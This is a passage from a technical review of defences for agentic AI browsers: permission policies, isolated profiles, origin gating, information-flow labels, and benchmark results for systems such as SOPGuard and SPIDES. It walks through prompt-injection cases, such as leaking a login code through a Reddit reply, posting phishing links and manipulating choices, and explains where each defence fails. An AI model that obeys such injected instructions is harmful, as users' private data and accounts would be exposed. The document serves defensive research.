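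Each system has a weak point. Conseca's prototype treats file names as trusted, even though a stranger may have named an attachment the user saved. A user can also undermine the isolation by pasting a stranger's text into the request. Progent's policy writer reads tool results, so its guarantee depends on whoever approves the expansions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may cause Progent's updates to loosen its restrictions. The solver can identify such a change but cannot stop a user from approving it.

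ceLLMate does not reliably refuse unmatched actions. If a site's sitemap is incomplete, the system falls back on whatever protection existed before, so a missing entry could leave a harmful action unchecked. The researchers wrote their GitLab sitemap by hand, and ceLLMate would need many sites to publish and maintain their own. It also does not check WebSockets, a type of connection that many sites use for live updates.

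The code that implements a sound design can still contain errors. Michael and Roesner found that none of the systems they surveyed had enforcement software that had been proved correct.

### When the policy is wrong

Deterministic software enforces a policy even when the policy is wrong. In one of Meng and colleagues' tests, the user wanted to add a sofa costing less than $300 to a wishlist. The model instead chose a policy that allowed the agent to add items below a price limit to the shopping cart. This would have blocked the action the user asked for and allowed one the user had not requested. In another case, the model allowed the agent to create a board of saved items but not to rename it, so the agent could not have finished the task. Overly narrow policies are inconvenient, but overly broad ones let an attacker do more.

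User review can catch these mistakes, but a readable explanation may not match the rule. In the Conseca example, the explanation limits recipients to the list of work contacts, but the rule accepts any address that contains "@work.com", including one at a longer domain that begins with that name. A user who relied on the explanation would grant a broader permission than it describes. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, or perhaps automated checks, to find such mismatches.

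People make similar mistakes when they write the rules themselves. The developers of the GitHub assistant listed the commands it could run, but some of these could start other commands that the developers meant to prohibit. Eykholt and colleagues also examined the open-source assistant OpenClaw, which has separate rules for the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool that can override one another. They warn that users may misconfigure such a policy and an audit may miss the error, because the rules are valid but do not express what the user wanted.

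Reusing an old decision causes its own problems. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites tests of Janus, a system that can turn one decision into a general rule. In these tests, which used simulated users, a rule that suited the first case did not always suit later ones. Withdrawing a permission can also fail. In the system that *AC4A* (2026) describes, two permissions may cover the same calendar entries, so the agent may keep its access after the user removes one.

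### Attacks that stay within the policy

Even under a correct policy, an attacker can use any permission that the task requires. If the user asks the agent to comment on a GitLab report, ceLLMate has to allow comments, and it does not check what they contain, so an injection could make the agent post a phishing link. Meng and colleagues left out a benchmark's Reddit attacks because most of them put harmful content in a comment that the agent was allowed to post. In the Conseca example, no rule covers the body of the email, so an injected instruction could make the agent send a colleague something that Alice wanted to keep private.

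An attacker may only need to influence which option the agent chooses. Two of AgentDojo's travel attacks try to persuade the agent to pick a different, legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues excluded both from their tests because they did not design Progent to stop such attacks, so the 1.0 per cent success rate does not cover them. They argue that even a person could not detect the manipulation if the attacker controlled the information about the hotels.

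Narrower rules can reduce this risk. A policy that allows messages to only one named recipient is safer than one that allows them to anyone at a company, but it does not reveal why the agent wrote what it did. *SPIDES* points out that ceLLMate does not track whether untrusted content influenced a permitted request. Tracking that influence requires information-flow control.

### Can software predict what a user would allow?

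Users soon tire of systems that ask them about every piece of data. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict the users' answers. They recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. In each of 20 scenarios, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool. They could answer yes or no, permanently or just for that occasion. Five scenarios included data that the tool did not need.

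Participants gave permanent permission for 56 per cent of requests about entertainment but only 22 per cent of those about finance. Of the participants, 97 per cent allowed unnecessary access at least once, and nobody made the appropriate choice every time. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some data, they shared it about 78 per cent of the time.

However, individual participants were fairly consistent, which made their decisions predictable. Wu and colleagues combined a language model, given a person's earlier decisions, with a method based on the choices of similar people. They tested this combination on 7,563 permanent decisions from 181 participants, leaving out the one-off answers.

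| Test | Share of predictions that were correct |
|---|---|
| All requests | 85.1% |
| The 25.9% of requests with the most confident predictions | 94.4% |
| All requests, with no earlier decisions from that person | 66.9% |
| All requests, with decisions from one to four earlier queries | 77.7% |

Participants had allowed about 69 per cent of the requests in this dataset, so a program that approved every request would have been slightly more accurate than the predictor without any history. With the full history, the predictor still granted 15 per cent of the requests that participants had refused. If it handled only the requests where its confidence was high, users would have to decide roughly three-quarters of requests themselves, and about one automatic decision in 18 would still be wrong.

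Predicting that a user would agree to share data is a poor substitute for consent, because the user hasn't agreed and may not know about the request. If a user chooses "always share" for a particular tool and type of data, software can apply that decision later. But extending it to a new type of data means predicting what the user would choose. A user could knowingly consent to let the predictor decide, but that wouldn't show that they agreed to any particular disclosure.

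The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the predictor's decisions with participants' own choices, so a perfectly accurate predictor would repeat their oversharing. Wu and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and want users to decide uncertain cases, correct mistakes and withdraw permissions. Sensitive data would need particular care. The predictor was right only 59 per cent of the time for payment details, mostly because it refused access that participants would have allowed. For employment details and travel history, it granted 29 per cent of the requests that participants had refused.

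## How should an agent be kept apart from the user's accounts and from unrelated sites?

A permission system has to make the right decision about every action an agent proposes. Separation avoids many of those decisions by keeping accounts and sites out of the agent's reach, even if an attacker controls everything the model outputs. It can support two guarantees:

- A compromised agent cannot reach accounts that the user did not give it.
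- A compromised agent cannot read from or act on sites unrelated to its task.

Keeping an agent out of the user's other accounts requires that its browser hold no cookies or passwords for those accounts and that it cannot obtain any elsewhere. Keeping it off unrelated sites requires that someone has correctly decided which sites the task needs and that software enforces the decision on every page load. A browser can provide one protection without the other. For example, an agent with no accounts could still fill in forms on any site, and an agent confined to the user's bank could still send money to a stranger if logged in.

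### Brave's separate profile

Brave's design mainly protects the user's accounts. When the user turns on AI browsing, the browser creates a separate profile for the agent and keeps cookies, logged-in state, caches and other site data from passing between it and the user's ordinary profile. An injected instruction can still make the agent open the website of a bank where the user is signed in, but the agent's profile has no cookie for the bank, so the agent will see a sign-in page. In the attack on Comet, an agent with a profile like this would have been signed out of both the user's Perplexity account and Gmail.

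Brave also stops the agent from opening some pages:

- The browser's internal pages, such as its settings
- Pages that do not use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection
- Extension pages in the Chrome Web Store
- Sites that Safe Browsing, Google's service for detecting dangerous websites, has flagged

Blocking the agent from the browser's settings and extension store protects the separation, because an agent that could change settings or install an extension might weaken the browser for later sessions. Without HTTPS, anyone who controls the network between the user and a site can add instructions to the page.

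The user has to start AI browsing by hand because Brave considers it inherently risky. Brave's ordinary assistant, Leo, can suggest using the agent but cannot start it without the user's consent. Otherwise, an injection in a page that Leo was summarising might start an agent with far more power than Leo. The agent's profile also looks different from the ordinary one, which makes it less likely that someone will sign in to their bank in the wrong window.

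Brave does not ask for permission site by site because, in its experience, frequent prompts with little information teach people to ignore warnings. The agent can therefore open any page that isn't blocked, and the profile does little to keep it away from sites unrelated to the task.

### What happens after the user signs in

An agent can compare headphones without an account, but ordering them often requires one. Once the user signs in to a shop inside the agent's profile, the profile stores the shop's cookie, and a compromised agent can use it. According to Brave's help page, the profile and its data remain after the user closes the window. A user who signs in on Monday may therefore expose the account to a malicious page that the agent reads on Friday, unless the session has expired or the user has signed out or cleared the data.

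Signing an agent in to the user's email can also expose accounts that the user never gave it, because the inbox receives password-reset links for those accounts, and login codes like the one stolen in the attack on Comet.

An agent can also receive personal information without cookies. Brave's help page suggests turning on Leo's memory so that the agent can use the user's preferences and past research. An attacker could try to extract those details through an injection even if the agent is not signed in to anything. Brave shows the user any memory it proposes to save and lets them undo it. This helps keep injected text out of the memory but does not stop a compromised agent from reading genuine memories.

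### Logged-out and remote browsers

Other products also run the agent in a browser that starts without the user's logins. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) examined eight agents. Perplexity intended Comet to replace the user's main browser, and Claude for Chrome was an extension to an existing one. ChatGPT's agent and Google's Project Mariner used browsers on remote servers. Browser Use, an open-source agent, could open the user's own copy of Chrome with a separate profile that did not load their browsing history or saved passwords.

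A separate browser can still protect privacy poorly. Ukani and colleagues found 30 vulnerabilities, with at least one in every agent they studied. Some agents had privacy features disabled, and some filled in sensitive personal information on forms. The count includes only risks that a person using the underlying browser directly would not have faced. Ukani and colleagues also point out that many agents connect to the user's email, calendar or social media accounts. Separating cookies has no effect on those connections.

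Google's assistant Gemini Spark gained access to the user's own Chrome in July, including signed-in accounts and, with permission, saved logins, according to *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (Sood, 2026). Google's help page says that Spark may instead use a new remote browser that does not copy the user's local one. If a site asks for a login there, the task stops until the user takes over and signs in. Until then, a compromised agent cannot use the sessions in the user's local browser, although Spark may still draw on connected apps and earlier chats.

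OpenAI's retired browser, Atlas, also let users choose whether its Agent Mode was logged in. In the University of Washington tests, Agent Mode received personalised pages only when it was logged in.

As a short-term measure for all agentic browsers, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser that cannot read or change the user's cookies, history or stored site data. This would stop the agent from fetching private pages. It would also stop the silent sign-in attack, because the attacker's cookie would end up in the tools' browser and leave the user's session unchanged. A malicious page could still give the agent false information or make it leak the conversation.

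A logged-out agent can't see the user's order history, members' prices or inbox. Trail of Bits suggests asking the user to sign in when a task needs an account, which restores some convenience but exposes that account again.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google gives auto browse access to the sites where the user is already signed in, and tries to limit which of them the agent can use for each task. Parker describes a design called Agent Origin Sets. When the agent's main model proposes an origin, a gating function decides whether it is relevant to the task. Chrome then keeps two sets of approved origins for the session:

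- On read-only origins, the agent can read content but cannot click or type.
- On read-writable origins, the agent can do all three.

Parker gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients from one site and fills a shopping cart on another. The recipe site could be read-only and the supermarket read-writable. An injection in a comment on the recipe site might then make the agent order the wrong food, but the agent could not post the user's delivery address in a reply, because it could not type on that site. It also could not open the user's webmail, which would be in neither the read-only nor the read-writable set.

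Restricting the set R of origins an agent can read, and the set W it can write to, limits the number of routes by which data can move between sites. Since every writable origin is also readable, there are |W| × (|R| − 1) routes from one origin to a different one. An unrestricted agent in a browser with 20 signed-in sites has 20 × 19 = 380 routes. An agent that can only read a recipe site but can read and write to a supermarket site has 1 × (2 − 1) = 1 route, from the recipe site to the supermarket.

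Chrome can also enforce the limit before the model reads a page, by leaving out the content of any iframe from an origin outside the sets. For example, the user still sees an advertisement on the supermarket's page, but instructions hidden in it never enter the model's context window.

If the model tries to visit an origin outside the readable set, a separate model checks whether the origin is relevant before Chrome adds it to the set and starts loading the page. The same check applies when a page sends the browser to a new origin by itself, since an approved page could otherwise redirect the agent to an attacker's site. Chrome also restricts model-written addresses to known public ones, because an address can carry private data. For tools that do not involve web pages, the design distinguishes calls that read from calls that write, and checks whether they suit the task.

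### How far to trust the gating function

The gating function does not receive page content, so an injection in a page cannot reach it directly. A page that the user has shared can influence the main model's plan, but the main model cannot add an origin without the gating function's approval.

But the main model has read the pages and proposes the origins, so an attacker who controls that model can choose which origins the gating function considers. A user who wants cheap flights may need to visit an unfamiliar travel site, and an attacker can register a domain name that sounds like one. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Google determines relevance or how well that decision withstands malicious input.

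This design uses a probabilistic decision to choose which origins to approve and deterministic software to enforce that choice. The software can guarantee that the agent stays within the approved origins, but not that every approved origin is relevant or safe.

### What Google has shipped

The first version of Chrome's origin gating tracked only the read-writable set. Parker explained in December 2025 that Google needed to see how the limits affected real tasks before it could find the right balance. With only this set, Chrome cannot let the agent read the recipe site without also letting it type there. If both sites are writable, the agent can carry data in either direction between them, including from the supermarket to the recipe site's comment box.

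Google's later statements do not show that it has completed the design. Berschadski (2026) writes in *Future Mode Part 2*, an August article for business customers, that Chrome limits an agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", but he does not mention a read-only set or hidden iframes. Google's help page also describes a restriction to relevant sites without explaining how it works. In the University of Washington tests in early 2026, Chrome's assistant still read iframes from other origins when it summarised pages or answered questions, though auto browse may handle them differently.

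The public source code of Chromium (2025) provides some further evidence, because a version available by June 2026 contains many parts of the design. Each part has a switch that is on or off by default.

| Check in the code | Default |
|---|---|
| Control the agent's navigation between origins | On |
| Ask the user before the agent opens a sensitive site | On |
| Enforce a block list delivered through browser updates | On |
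| Confirm that the agent may go to a new origin | Off |
| Ask the user, and not a server, to confirm a new origin | Off |
| Hide iframes from other sites in screenshots | Off, as part of a screenshot method that is off |

Chromium's comments also describe a trial mode in which the browser queries a server about a new origin but only logs the answer. Google could use this to measure how often the gate would interrupt a task before turning the gate on. Another part of the code keeps a set of writable "mainframe" origins, which are those of the page in the tab itself rather than the iframes inside it. This is consistent with Parker's account of a simpler first version.

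Google can give released browsers different settings, so these defaults may not match what Chrome's users have. If Chrome used the defaults unchanged, the agent could move to a new site without a relevance check unless a list blocked the site or marked it as sensitive. The code shows that Google has built such a check, and Google's public statements suggest that some form of it is in use. There is no clear public evidence that the separate read-only set has shipped.

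Google was working in late November on a proposal for further limits on what AI agents can do in Chrome, according to Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026). Qué!'s *Google le pone correa a los agentes IA de Chrome* (2026) describes restricted sessions in which an agent would need permission before opening pages, clicking or running scripts. In October, Google also extended auto browse to paying subscribers in India on computers and Android phones, according to Kanchwala's *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*.

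A fixed list of sensitive sites avoids the need to judge relevance. Chrome's code can either ask the user about a listed site or refuse to open it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe Anthropic's Claude for Chrome as unable to open certain sensitive sites, such as banks. Blocking a site this way works even if the model is compromised, but it protects only listed sites, and the user cannot use the agent on those sites at all.

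### Trail of Bits' rule for one, several or no origins

Trail of Bits' proposed extension of the same-origin policy does not require anyone to judge relevance. The browser would list the origin of every page that the agent's tools load or the user attaches to the chat. Each file would count as a separate origin. The length of the list would determine which requests the agent could make:

- If the list is empty, the agent can make requests freely.
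- If it contains one origin, the agent can make requests only to that origin.
- If it contains several, the agent cannot make any requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

Suppose the user asks the agent to find the cheapest kettle at shops A, B and C. The list is empty, so the agent can open shop A. Opening A adds it to the list, and the agent can now search A's catalogue but cannot open B or C, so it cannot compare the three shops' prices.

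Starting with a web search would not help. Trail of Bits treats search as a tool that returns content from several origins, so the agent could read the results but not open any of them. The user could run three separate sessions and compare the prices themselves. They could also find the three product pages and attach them to one chat, where the agent could identify the cheapest kettle but not put it in the cart.

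This would rule out one of the main uses of an agentic browser. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reports that when Google launched auto browse, it gave the example of comparing prices on different airline and hotel websites.

In return, the rule would stop the theft of data from other sites without relying on the model. In Brave's attack on Comet, opening the discussion page would have added Reddit to the list, so the agent could not have opened the Perplexity account page or Gmail. But the rule would not protect everything the user types into the chat, because typing there does not add an origin. If the agent's only page belongs to an attacker, the agent could still send the attacker private details from the user's request. The rule also would not stop the Instagram attack if the agent leaked the messages through Instagram, since everything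 would happen on one origin.

Trail of Bits presents the rule as a long-term idea that needs more research, and reports no tests of it.

SOPGuard, the safeguard proposed in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, is less strict. It lets the agent read pages from several origins, but stops it from writing data from one origin into a page from another unless the user approves. In the kettle example, the agent could visit all three shops and report their prices, but it would need the user's approval to enter a model number from A in B's search box.

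When the researchers added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, the violation rate on their own benchmark fell to zero and running time rose by about 2 to 6 per cent, with no significant loss of usefulness. But SOPGuard doesn't protect the data if the user approves a malicious transfer.

### Keeping passwords from the model

When a task requires an account, a password manager can sign the agent in without showing the model the password, as Google's does in Chrome. Chromium's code includes a step where the user chooses among saved logins, and the browser stores that choice under the origin that requested it. This also protects against some phishing, because a fake bank might convince the model that it is genuine, but the browser would not normally have a saved login for its origin.

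A password manager alone cannot hide a password from the model. Once the manager has filled in the form, the password is on the page, and the browser must keep it out of the text and images sent to the model. Two of the agents in the University of Washington tests could read a password even when the page displayed only dots.

Keeping the password secret limits how long and how widely an attacker can do harm. A stolen password may work on another computer weeks later, and on other sites where the user has reused it. It may also let the attacker change the password and lock the user out, since many sites ask for the current password first. Keeping the password secret does not protect the account while the agent is signed in.

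Permission to sign in can also last longer than the task. Chrome's settings list the sites where the user has allowed Gemini to sign in automatically. Until the user removes a site from that list, the agent has access to their account there, even if they are signed out.

| Design | What it separates | Mechanism | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave's profile | The agent from accounts in the ordinary profile | Separate cookies and site data | Existing logins |
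| Logged-out or remote browser | The agent from the user's signed-in sessions | A browser that starts without the user's cookies | Anything that requires a login, until they sign in |
| Agent Origin Sets, as designed | The agent from sites outside the task | A model approves origins, and Chrome enforces the sets | Access to useful sites that the model rejects |
| Trail of Bits' proposed rule | Each site from every other site | Software limits requests by the origins in the session | Most tasks that involve several sites |
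| SOPGuard | Data from one origin from pages of another | Software stops the transfer until the user approves it | Time spent on approvals |
| Google Password Manager | The password from the model | The browser fills in the login | Little, apart from giving permission |

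## Can data flows be controlled whatever the model does?

Some tasks need both private data and a page that strangers can read. Keeping the agent away from unrelated accounts and sites does not help in these cases, so the software has to control how data moves between the private source and the public page. Some products already do this for web addresses, and researchers have designed broader controls that follow each piece of data through the agent.

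### Checking outgoing web addresses

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on the addresses that ChatGPT fetches automatically, because an address can carry private data to whoever runs the server. A crawler scans public pages, as a search engine does, and builds an index of addresses without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. If an address is in the index, the agent can load it. Otherwise, the software makes the agent try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

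If a crawler found an address on the public web, the model probably did not compose it from the user's data. A list of reputable sites would give weaker protection, because a link to a reputable site can redirect to an attacker's server. OpenAI says strict lists can also cause frequent false alarms.

OpenAI's check aims only to stop the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the web address itself. OpenAI does not promise that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, or that the site will not try to manipulate the user. The check also does not inspect text that the agent types into a page, so it would not have caught the leak in Brave's attack on Comet, where the agent posted the login code in a reply to a Reddit comment.

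OpenAI's Safe Url checks conversation data that is about to reach a third party. In March 2026, it covered page loads and bookmarks in the now-retired Atlas browser, and searches and page loads in deep research. Apps inside ChatGPT run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and prompts the user for consent.

Chrome's limit on model-written addresses is similar, though Parker does not explain how Chrome decides that an address is public.

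OpenAI's check on outgoing addresses still allows small leaks, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red. Such a check also protects only the parts of a product that use it, and the blog found that OpenAI had left an earlier version out of its Mac and iPhone apps.

### Labels that follow the data

To control more than addresses, the software has to track where data came from and who may see it. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) assigned each piece of data a security class and specified which classes could receive information from which. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets a class at least as restrictive as each of theirs. For example, if a program multiplies a secret salary by a public tax rate, the result is also secret.

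Information-flow control for agents usually needs two labels. An integrity label indicates whether an untrusted person could have influenced the data, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Combined data is trusted only if every part is trusted, and its permitted readers are those allowed to read every part.

Language models make this difficult because anything in the context window may affect anything the model writes. Once an agent has read one email from a stranger, the software has to treat all the agent's later output as untrusted. If the rules forbid untrusted data from influencing payments, the agent can't make any payment without approval, even one unrelated to the email.

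Willison's dual-model pattern, from 2023, keeps untrusted text away from the planning model, which chooses actions and can request tools. A separate, isolated model reads that text but cannot use tools. The software stores the text and the isolated model's answers as variables, which the planning model refers to by name.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the date of a dental appointment in an email and add it to their calendar. The planning model requests the email, which the software stores as variable 1. The planning model then asks the isolated model to extract the date, which becomes variable 2, and requests a calendar entry for that date. An injection in the email may trick the isolated model into returning the wrong date, but that model cannot send or delete anything.

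Two systems from 2025 combine this pattern with information-flow labels. In CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, the planning model writes a program from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks the source of each value and checks a policy before each tool call. FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the planning model work step by step and hides from it any data that would make its context window untrusted or restrict who may receive its output. In both systems, the isolated model can extract information from untrusted text but cannot act on it.

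CaMeL and FIDES were designed for tools that return labelled results and have specific effects, such as sending an email. *SPIDES* explains why both assumptions fail in a browser. An email's headers help software decide whether to trust the sender and who may read the message, but a shop's page can mix the shop's own text, strangers' reviews and the user's card details under one origin. What a click does depends on the page. The agent also has to see enough of the page to know what to click, so a planning model that never sees it cannot easily adapt.

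Three systems published in 2026 address these problems in different ways.

| System | What it labels | What the planning model sees | When it asks the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPGuard | The origin of each piece of data | The whole page | Before the agent writes data from one origin into another |
| Untrusted Content Masking | Parts of a page that the site's owner cannot vouch for | The rest of the page, and short answers about the hidden parts | Before the agent receives free text from a hidden part |
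| SPIDES | The integrity and permitted readers of each part of a page | The parts that would not tighten its current labels, and any others it reveals | Before an action that breaks its rules on untrusted influence or permitted readers |

### SOPGuard tracks origins

When an agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text and the page's origin in a database. When the agent produces something new, such as an average of figures from two sites, SOPGuard gives the result both origins. Before the agent types into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's origins with the page's and asks the user to approve any mismatch.

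Software cannot easily determine which sources a model used to write a sentence. It could label every sentence with the origins of everything the agent has read, but this would cause many false alarms. SOPGuard instead prompts the agent's own model to identify which earlier items each new piece of text came from.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* tested these answers with data from two to ten origins. It measured the overlap between the true set of origins, O, and the model's answer, O′, as |O ∩ O′| ÷ |O ∪ O′|, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 averaged at least 0.955 for every number of origins. These scores are high, but SOPGuard is still partly probabilistic because it relies on the model's answers. It always compares the labels in the same way, but if the model fails to list the user's bank as a source, SOPGuard will not stop the agent from posting the bank data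 elsewhere.

Recognising the attacks would be harder. The classifier BrowseSafe missed 41 to 64 per cent of the same benchmark's injected pages, depending on the type of site. Another detector, WARD, missed at most 2 per cent but wrongly flagged 26 to 47 per cent of clean pages.

### Untrusted Content Masking hides parts of the page

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes hiding untrusted content from the planning model. The site's owner marks the parts of each page that they cannot vouch for, such as reviews and advertisements. The browser replaces each part with a numbered placeholder, so the agent can see where a review is and click on it without reading it.

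If the agent needs information from a hidden part, it asks an isolated model a question and specifies the type of answer, which can be yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date or a choice from a list. The software rejects any answer that does not fit the specified type. The agent can ask about each part at most five times per task, and a list can have at most ten options, so the agent cannot easily reconstruct hidden text from the answers.

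If the labels are correct, an injected instruction cannot reach the planning model as text. The researchers call this control-flow protection because it stops an attacker from adding steps to the agent's plan. It does not protect the data that the plan's existing steps use. For example, if the agent has to choose among projects with hidden names, an attacker may make the isolated model identify the wrong one, and the agent may then give a colleague access to it.

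Attackers have less influence when an answer depends on many sources. The isolated model reads each review in a separate call with a fresh context window, so a malicious review can corrupt its own rating but not those of other reviews. An attacker would need to control many reviews to change the overall result reliably.

Nikolić and colleagues tested the system on 100 tasks across ten websites they had built. Three models completed about as many tasks as they did without masking, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Around 15 per cent of tasks became cheaper, perhaps because the agent had less clutter to process. On GitLab, four of 41 kinds of task required free text, such as a contributor's name, so the agents could not complete them. When the researchers let the isolated model return text after the user approved it, the agents did as well as they had without the defence.

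For a security test, the researchers strengthened an existing set of GitLab attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 17 per cent of the time without a defence, 8 per cent with a warning in the model's instructions and never with masking. The test covered only 12 attacker goals, so the better reason to expect no successful attacks with masking is that the design gave the injected instructions no route to the planning model.

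### SPIDES's shop page

SPIDES also hides content, but it tracks what the agent has revealed and restricts the agent's later actions accordingly. Users list the origins whose operators they trust, and those operators label parts of their pages. SPIDES treats everything from other origins as untrusted and public.

Each label has the form (I, R). The integrity label, I, is either trusted or untrusted. The set of readers, R, can include the user and any number of web origins. R is "public" when it includes the user and every origin. The software also gives the agent's context window a label, which starts as (trusted, public).

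*SPIDES* illustrates the labels with a shop page for a pair of earbuds. The page has a heading with the name and price, a customer review that contains an injected instruction, and the last four digits of the user's saved card.

| Part of the page | Integrity | Readers | At first | After the agent reveals the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | Trusted | Public | Visible | Visible |
| Review | Untrusted | Public | Hidden | Hidden |
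| Saved card | Trusted | The user and shop.com | Hidden | Visible |

SPIDES hides a part of the page if revealing it would tighten the context window's label. If the context window has the label (I꜀, R꜀), the software hides content labelled (I, R) when:

(I꜀ = trusted and I = untrusted) or R꜀ ⊄ R

The symbol ⊄ means that the first set has at least one member not in the second. At first, R꜀ is public. The heading is trusted and public, so it meets neither condition and stays visible. The review meets the first condition because it is untrusted. The card is trusted, but it meets the second condition because the public includes origins that may not read it.

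The agent can refer to a hidden value without seeing it. It can have an isolated model process the review, and the software stores the answer as another hidden variable. It can also enter the card's variable into a form. To read a value itself, the agent asks the software to reveal it.

When the agent reveals the card, the set of permitted readers for the context window shrinks from the public to the user and shop.com. The context window's integrity label stays trusted because the card details came from the shop, so the review remains hidden. If the agent later reveals the review too, the context window becomes untrusted. Labels can only become more restrictive during a session.

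### How the labels restrict actions

Before each action, SPIDES can apply two tests. The first passes if no untrusted data has influenced the agent's context window or the action's inputs. The second passes if the destination is allowed to read all the data the action might send.

Actions that could use the authority of an account, such as clicking a button or submitting a form on a trusted site, must pass the first test. Actions that only send data, such as typing into a form without submitting it, need to pass only one of the two tests. The software asks the user about any browser action that fails these requirements. It always allows the agent to look at pages. It always blocks tools that run arbitrary code, because it cannot predict what the code will do.

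| What the agent has revealed | Click "buy" at shop.com | Type the card details at shop.com | Type the card details on another site |
|---|---|---|---|
| The card | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The card and the review | Needs approval | Allowed | Needs approval |

If the agent has revealed only the card, SPIDES lets it type the card details on another site. No untrusted text could have influenced that decision, and a user may have good reason to ask an agent to send private data somewhere new. After the agent reads the review, an attacker may have influenced it, so SPIDES requires approval for the transfer.

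SPIDES therefore protects private data from attackers but not from the model's own mistakes. If the agent confuses two tabs and types the card details into the wrong form, these rules can stop it only if it has also read untrusted text.

### Testing against an attacker who controls the model

The researchers built a benchmark, MicroNet, because earlier ones did not combine legitimate transfers between sites with attacks both within and between origins. It has 28 linked websites, including a shop, a social network and a search engine, with 470 pages in total. The simulated user trusts 16 of the sites. The benchmark includes 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving data between origins, and 56 attacks. Half the attacks are designed to make the agent take an unauthorised action and half to leak private data.

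Fifty of the attacks use injected instructions. Whenever one reached the planning model, the researchers replaced the model's choice of actions with a fixed sequence that would achieve the attacker's goal, so that the software got no credit for a model's refusal. The other six attacks use false data, such as a value that the agent relies on to choose an action. For these, the researchers could not write the output the attacker would want in advance, so they let the models respond normally.

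They ran the benchmark five times with each of five models: the Sol and Terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The ranges below run from the lowest model average to the highest.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58.2–91.1% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58.2–93.2% |
| Untrusted Content Masking | 4.6–6.8% | 42.9–67.5% |
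| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

Content masking stopped every injected instruction, but 43.3 to 63.3 per cent of the false-data attacks succeeded. The overall attack success rate is low because only six of the 56 attacks used false data. The planning model received short answers about untrusted text, and the system did not restrict what the model did with them. SPIDES also allows the agent to read such an answer, but then treats the context window as untrusted.

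SPIDES completed more tasks than content masking with every model, partly because its isolated model can produce free text that stays hidden. It also completed more tasks than the undefended agent with both Claude Opus models. Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked some responses when the model received login details or phishing messages, and SPIDES avoided some of these blocks by hiding the text. Its advantage over the undefended agent comes from how the companies' filters behave, so it may not last.

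*SPIDES* estimates that tasks cost an average of $0.37 to $1.42 each with its defence, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence. SPIDES also required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. But when every system had to provide the same guarantees, by asking for approval where necessary, SPIDES generally completed the most tasks with few approvals.

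The results are good, but the same researchers designed the system, the benchmark and its labels. SPIDES received a correct label for every part of every page, which no agent would get on today's web. The test shows that the rules work when the labels are right.

### Why SOPGuard scores zero on its own benchmark

SOPGuard reduced violations to zero on SOPBench but let through more than half of MicroNet's attacks with every model. The results differ because SOPBench counts only private data that an agent copies from one origin to another, which is exactly what SOPGuard checks for. MicroNet also includes harmful actions such as unauthorised purchases, and leaks within a single origin.

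In one MicroNet attack, a message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile on the same network. SOPGuard did not ask for approval, because the data never left the site, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES stopped the attack every time. Its rule on who may read data would have let the agent type the address into the profile, but the agent could not save the change because it had read an untrusted message.

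The opposite problem arises in an ordinary task where the agent compares a discount on one site with the regular price on another, which requires carrying the product's name between them. SOPGuard requested approval in all 25 runs, 33 times in total. SPIDES made no requests in 21 runs, and its nine requests in the other four had different causes.

*SPIDES* argues from such cases that restoring the same-origin policy is neither sufficient nor necessary to protect users of agentic browsers. The attack through the profile shows that it is not sufficient. The claim that it is unnecessary depends on the browser having better information than the origin. A browser with detailed labels can allow harmless transfers between sites, but on an unlabelled page it may know little more than the origin. SOPGuard is less precise, but it does not need any website to cooperate.

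### What the guarantee assumes

SPIDES depends on site operators to label their pages honestly and correctly. An operator could mark an attacker's text as trusted, and a cross-site scripting flaw could let someone else change the labels. Mistakes are more likely than dishonesty, and SPIDES does not handle all of them safely. On a trusted site, unlabelled content inherits a label from the surrounding part of the page. If there is none to inherit, SPIDES treats the content as trusted and public. If an operator adds a comment section and forgets to label it, SPIDES may therefore trust strangers' comments as much as the site's own text.

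When Nikolić and colleagues wrongly marked the description of a GitLab issue as trusted in their own system, the attack success rate rose from zero to 6 per cent, close to the 8 per cent when the defence was a simple warning. Because the system's guarantee depended on correct labels, the mistake left the agent with only the model's own resistance to injections.

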